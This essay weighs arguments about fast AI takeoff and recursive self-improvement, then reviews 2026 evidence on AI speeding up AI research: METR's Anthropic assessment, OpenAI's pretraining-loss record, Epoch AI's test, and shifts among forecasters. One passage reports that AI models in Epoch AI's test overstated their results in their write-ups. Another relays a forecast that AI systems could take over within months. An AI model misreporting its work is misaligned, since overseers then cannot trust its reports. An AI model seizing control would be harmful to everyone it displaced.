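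This difference determines whether a fast takeoff needs self-improvement. A team of 30 could do 30 person-years of work in a year. Three million person-years would take 3,000 researchers a thousand years, so takeoff could be fast only if vast numbers of AI systems did the research. Byrnes explains this using Bostrom's formula, in which the speed of improvement equals effort divided by difficulty. People who expect language models to take off assume that the effort will increase enormously, while Byrnes assumes that the difficulty will be low.

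Byrnes expects so little work at the end because a brain-like AI wouldn't become impressive early by imitating human text, the way language models did. It would have to work its way up to human understanding, as AlphaZero had to work out how to play. By the time it could do anything that language models couldn't, it would have nearly everything it needed to go further. Byrnes thinks at most two years would pass between the method seeming irrelevant and superintelligence, and that a single training run might take it from one stage to the other.

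Very little of this argument depends on recursive self-improvement, which Byrnes says a sudden takeoff doesn't require. AI systems that are excellent at AI research would appear along the way, but they would only cut a bit off the end of an already short period. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized them, since an AI that good at research would already be good at everything else.

Byrnes's AI would improve itself in the broad sense, because it would learn from its own experience. But the cortex doesn't rewrite its learning rule, and an AI modelled on it wouldn't have to either. It could be an ordinary neural network trained with a rule that people chose. So someone could reject the uniqueness assumption completely and still expect takeoff to be over almost before anyone notices.

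Readers raised several objections. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected inefficient versions of the new method to come first. He expected someone to use a far larger cluster to train a system that automated big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He also questioned whether a simple core means quick progress, since a 30-page guide could explain much of how language models work, yet getting them this far took many years.

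The comparison with AlphaZero may not help Byrnes's argument much. Greenblatt estimated that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If a project's computing power doubled every six months, that increase would take between two and a half and four years, although developers with a large spare data centre could reach it sooner.

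Another reader argued that evolution can find only changes that help immediately, so the brain's design probably consists of many separate innovations, each useful by itself. If there were 20, an AI with the first few might be impressive, and the rest might take a lot of work. Byrnes answered that an AI with only a few would do nothing that language models couldn't already do, so it wouldn't impress anyone. A third reader supported Byrnes with the example of the steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

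Byrnes's answer could explain why a takeoff would come as a surprise, but it doesn't show that the remaining work would be small. Byrnes relies on the simple core for that claim, and nobody has found this core.

Byrnes also expected language models to remain research tools, like code editors and search engines. If they become more than that, they might help discover the new learning method, and automated AI research would then play a part in Byrnes's scenario. Byrnes considered this possibility but thought it mattered little, since the takeoff after the discovery would be just as sudden.

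### If everything improves itself, will nothing speed up?

The uniqueness assumption understates how common self-improvement is. Some critics of fast takeoff correctly point out that feedback loops are everywhere, but then make the opposite mistake of concluding that AI will bring nothing new.

At the start of the 2008 debate, Hanson correctly observed that tools can help improve one another in cycles. His essay, the first in his book with Yudkowsky, is about companies that make tools. One type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. A lathe, for example, can make parts for a better lathe. Hanson expected AI to develop as industry did, with many people building on one another's inventions over decades, but he still thought growth could speed up. As Christiano recalls, Hanson suggests in his later book about uploaded human brains that other AI systems might follow within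 a few years and double their own productivity in weeks.

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, did draw the stronger conclusion in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which MIRI's reply quotes at length. He writes that most systems are already recursively self-improving. Better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, larger empires can conquer more land, and people with more money can invest more. Civilisation also improves its own ability to solve problems, because that ability lies mostly in shared tools such as books and computers. Chollet argues that bottlenecks and counter-reactions always keep such progress roughly linear. He gives the example of physics, which he says advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years.

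Yudkowsky accepts that the world is full of self-improvement if the term covers any positive feedback loop. But these loops run at very different speeds. Money invested at 5% doubles in 14 years, while the neutrons in an exploding nuclear weapon double in about a hundred-millionth of a second. Both fit Chollet's definition, so we can't infer from the definition how fast an AI would improve.

Yudkowsky also disputes Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast but had only ordinary computers for their experiments, progress might be 50 times as fast. That would waste 95% of the extra thinking speed but still fit ten years of progress into about ten weeks.

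Chollet's claim that no complex system grows by a constant multiple is wrong, as Yudkowsky shows with the example of world output. But the example doesn't show that AI will take off quickly, since world output takes decades to double. Yudkowsky also largely agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human institutions and guesses that a single unified AI won't have the same trouble.

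In 2008, Yudkowsky answered readers who said that humanity was already improving itself: "Inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry." The same answer applies to Chollet. Yudkowsky thought people overlook the algorithms in their brains because they can't observe them by introspection, and that they have to compare themselves with a chimpanzee to see what a change in circuitry can do.

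This is a good reason not to treat the history of science as a forecast for AI, but we can't infer from it alone which loop will be faster. A change to the circuitry could have a very large effect, as it apparently did in human evolution, or a small one, such as making an AI's memory 2% more reliable.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, gave the most relaxed version of the "already improving" argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He sees recursive self-improvement as a continuous process that includes compilers, code editors, search engines and now AI agents, all of which help engineers build the next tools. He said we had been in an intelligence explosion for decades and called it "business as usual". He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in economic output figures and couldn't find it, because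 each technology spreads too slowly to visibly change the growth trend. He expected the same of AI, with growth staying at around 2% a year.

Patel objected that an AI able to replace a person differs from earlier tools because it is itself labour. Billions of them could start companies and invent things, much as billions of extra people would. He added that growth has sped up before, from about 0.2% to 2% a year with the Industrial Revolution. At 0.2% an economy doubles in about 350 years, and at 2% in 35. A similar jump to 20%, which Patel considers plausible, would cut the doubling time to under four years, though that could still be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

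Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, since they took over work people used to do, and that growth carried on as before. But his forecast depends less on this history than on a prediction about what AI will be able to do. He doubts that anyone will suddenly have a "fully general human in a box", and expects AI to manage some tasks and fail at others. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that this partly denies the premise of the question, which was what would happen once AI could do everything a person can.

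Karpathy's example of gradual automation is a call centre where AI handles 80% of the work and people handle the rest. If AI research went the same way, it could become at most five times as fast, however quickly the AI did its share. If AI could do the remaining 20% as well, that limit would disappear. Both systems could be called "self-improving", so the term doesn't help us predict which of them we will get.

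## What has happened now that neural networks help to build neural networks?

According to LessWrong's wiki, self-improvement would be harder for neural networks than for seed AIs. Nobody has built a seed AI, and the systems now speeding up AI research are ordinary neural networks such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. They write code and run experiments for the people who train the next network, so they help improve AI by automating research, without directly modifying themselves.

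### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. According to figures published by OpenAI, the tenth of its researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 worth over the summer.

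Neither figure measures progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their usual speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would require AI to also speed up the work that people lead.

The amount of code is also a poor guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI helped much. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that the increase still implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done. That argument assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

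Staff can also report how much faster they feel. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into each hour. The post describes it as very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much at the time.

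METR (2026) had similar doubts in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models carried very little risk from automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR later got much better data. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal records of test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

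METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included models that Anthropic had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated these models by when most employees got access, so that they could share a timeline with the public ones. METR then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, where 1 is the earlier pace |
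|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in almost two. This figure applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers and are easy to score. Progress on messier work could be slower.

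METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers can see many of the scores behind the estimate of 1.9, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the 80%. METR has some independence, since it runs on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

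The redactions also affected what the public learned earlier. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

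### Could something else explain the speed-up?

The obvious rival explanation is a change in training methods. Around 2024, developers began using much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. They used it to teach models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that abilities began to improve faster at about that time on three of four measures. The fourth, based on programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration.

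In a Shortform post, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled when coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they did originally. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once. Anthropic may have got the benefits of reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

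This is a serious objection because it explains both accelerations with one cause. It also fits Anthropic's account of the large jump in ability that came with its Mythos model. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. But METR had internal evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't see, and METR distinguishes what started the acceleration from what sustains it now. Reasoning training could have started the acceleration in 2025, while AI assistance became more important in 2026.

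The shape of the curve is uncertain too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fitted other lines to METR's chart. One has a sudden jump at Mythos, followed by a pace about 1.6 times the earlier one. dprkay tentatively concludes that the pace was about 1.5 times the earlier one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. If so, progress was still speeding up during the year, which would matter more than a single change from one steady pace to another. But with so few models and such large error bars, several different curves fit the data.

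### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI released a different kind of evidence on 22 November. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that tracking how well models predict the next token is key to understanding progress in AI.

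The measure is *pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 50% and the next 25%, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 1.04.

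The table gives values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column shows the probability a model would have to give every correct token to get the same loss.

| Model or range | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

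*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the 13 models on OpenAI's chart for METR. OpenAI had tested them on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

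AI assistance is only one possible reason. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks we should start by assuming that ordinary human work had accumulated. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply those advances to a large supply of chips it hadn't been able to use well.

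In that case, the seven-fold figure exaggerates the change. The model with a loss of 0.76 seems to have arrived about three and a half years after GPT-4. Over that period, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, only twice the earlier rate. A delay followed by a rush would make the loss level off and then fall steeply, even if the underlying research never sped up.

The chart may also have a measurement problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and that the chart may not correct for this. If the new method needs 90 tokens for text that used to need 100, a model that predicts the whole text equally well would have a loss of 0.89 per token instead of 0.80, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. An uncorrected change could hide earlier progress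 and make the later fall in loss look more sudden. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement error explains the chart's shape, but Toby Ord considers it a concern.

Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) makes the same point for Anthropic and publishes the company's loss record, which also falls over time.

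The two companies' records partly complement each other. If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI had its reasoning speed-up in 2024, the faster pretraining progress of 2026 could be the second acceleration that seemed to be missing. But it appears in a different measure, and delayed human work could plausibly explain it, so it is only weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

### Can AI invent a better training method?

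A direct test gave much less impressive results. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported on models that tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

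The test covers one problem, so it can't measure how much AI helps across a whole company. But it does show that AI could be doing a lot of useful work while people still supply the important ideas. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found something similar at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

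The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that even full automation would cause an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive test scores, that real research is harder than the tests, and that companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the current pace. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

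In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a loop sustains itself if the product of its elasticities is greater than 1. A loop that needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself would have a product of 0.1 to 0.2, and its feedback would make progress about 11% to 25% faster. METR's central figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 60% faster. If the true pace is 1.3 instead of 1.9, the speedup is about 23%, which is within Naam's range.

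Naam published this in September, before METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss record. The new evidence suggests that the loop is stronger than he thought, but doesn't show that it has reached the threshold. This comparison can't rule that out either, because a loop above the threshold would not settle at any fixed speed-up.

### How did forecasters respond?

In November, many forecasters moved their dates earlier. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, so METR's estimate of about 2 times was a surprise. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others had not expected this, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months.

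In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to work out how much AI must be helping researchers if progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Suppose half of all progress used to come from more chips and half from better software. If chips still contribute 0.5 and total progress rises from 1 to 2, software must contribute 1.5 instead of 0.5, so it must improve three times as fast.

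If software research depends equally on labour and on chips for experiments, tripling its pace with the same chips takes nine times as much labour, because √9 = 3. Cotra allows for a speed-up in software of two to three times, which gives 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about 10. (If labour is only a third of the research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the same two to three times would need 8 to 27 times as much labour.)

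Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate. But METR itself criticised staff surveys in May, and the calculation assumes AI caused nearly all of the acceleration. If reasoning training caused half of it, much less help from AI would explain the rest. Cotra says that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year, but stresses how uncertain the inputs are.

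Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by late 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

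Ord objects that AI can prove things but has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or find new fields. Patel answers that this weakness matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want a method that works, whereas mathematicians mainly want to understand something. An AI that tirelessly combines known ideas and tests the results could therefore be more useful in machine learning than in mathematics.

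That seems right about what companies want, but checking results is harder in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, whereas testing a new training method may require an expensive run, and a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. The models also did badly on Epoch AI's test, which is the kind of problem Patel expects AI to be good at. They may soon do better, as they did in mathematics, but we can't infer from that comparison how soon.

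Paul Christiano had long argued for a gradual takeoff, but in November he predicted very rapid progress very soon, said AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also greatly shortened its timelines. Mowshowitz gives somewhat less than a 50% chance that an AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 unless someone slows development.

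These forecasts mostly concern *when* AI will automate research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates this from *what happens next*. Tom Davidson made a strong update towards early automation, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He made only a moderate update towards an explosion afterwards, which depends on three links:

- **From ability to labour.** A moderate rise in ability brought a large rise in useful research labour, so Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did.
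- **From labour to research.** Progress doubled without a matching acceleration in chips. This counts against the view that a shortage of chips makes extra labour almost useless, but the shortage could still start to matter later.
- **From research to ability.** Some of the gains came from reasoning training, which suggests that research pays off slightly better than he had thought.

Progress did speed up, so anyone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour should update more on the last link. Davidson concludes that the evidence "could go either way". Christiano's changed forecast is compatible with his older view, because a gradual takeoff that is well under way can have very little time left.

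### Does acceleration without an explosion count against a fast takeoff?

AI has helped to build AI for years, at first a little and then a lot, without causing an intelligence explosion. Models of gradual takeoff predict this. People who expect a fast takeoff reply that they never thought small productivity gains would set off an explosion, so its absence so far is very weak evidence against their view.

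The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the events up to 2026 were under each view. Suppose someone starts out thinking a gradual and a fast takeoff equally likely. If the events had a 90% chance under the gradual view and a 60% chance under the fast view, that person's probability of a fast takeoff should fall from 50% to 40%. If they had an 85% chance under the fast view, it should fall only to about 49%. Few people wrote down predictions precise enough to settle which figure is right, and forecasters who looked for bets on the next few years struggled to find any on which the two sides disagreed.

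The evidence from 2026 also affects different versions of fast takeoff differently. On the threshold view that Christiano attributed to Soares and Yudkowsky, AI adds little to its own development until one innovation changes everything. That view becomes less likely the more AI contributes without an explosion. *AI 2027* instead describes acceleration that builds up through automated research. Such a scenario predicts a doubling in 2026, though by Mowshowitz's reckoning it came several months early. Byrnes's scenario is harder to test because it depends on a method nobody has found yet. However, he expected language models to remain research tools like search engines, and they already seem to be more than that.

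Several observations over the next year or two would separate a loop that sustains itself from one that gives a limited boost.

| Observation | If the boost is limited | If the loop sustains itself |
|---|---|---|
| Pace at Anthropic | Settles at perhaps two or three times the old rate | Keeps rising well beyond that |
| Effect of a fixed supply of chips | Gains shrink as experiments run short | Gains keep speeding up |
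| Other companies | One speed-up each, soon after they adopt reasoning training | Further speed-ups as AI takes over more research |
| Tests like Epoch AI's, with methods too new for the models to know | AI still gets a small part of the human gain | AI matches or beats the human method |

The pace at Anthropic is the easiest to follow and to misread. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't keep accelerating, so a rise from 2 to 3 wouldn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. The supply of chips gives a clearer test, because a company that buys more chips every year could keep speeding up even with a weak loop. Outsiders would need to know how much computing power each model and its experiments used, but Raschka notes that OpenAI's loss chart omits even the computing power used for training.
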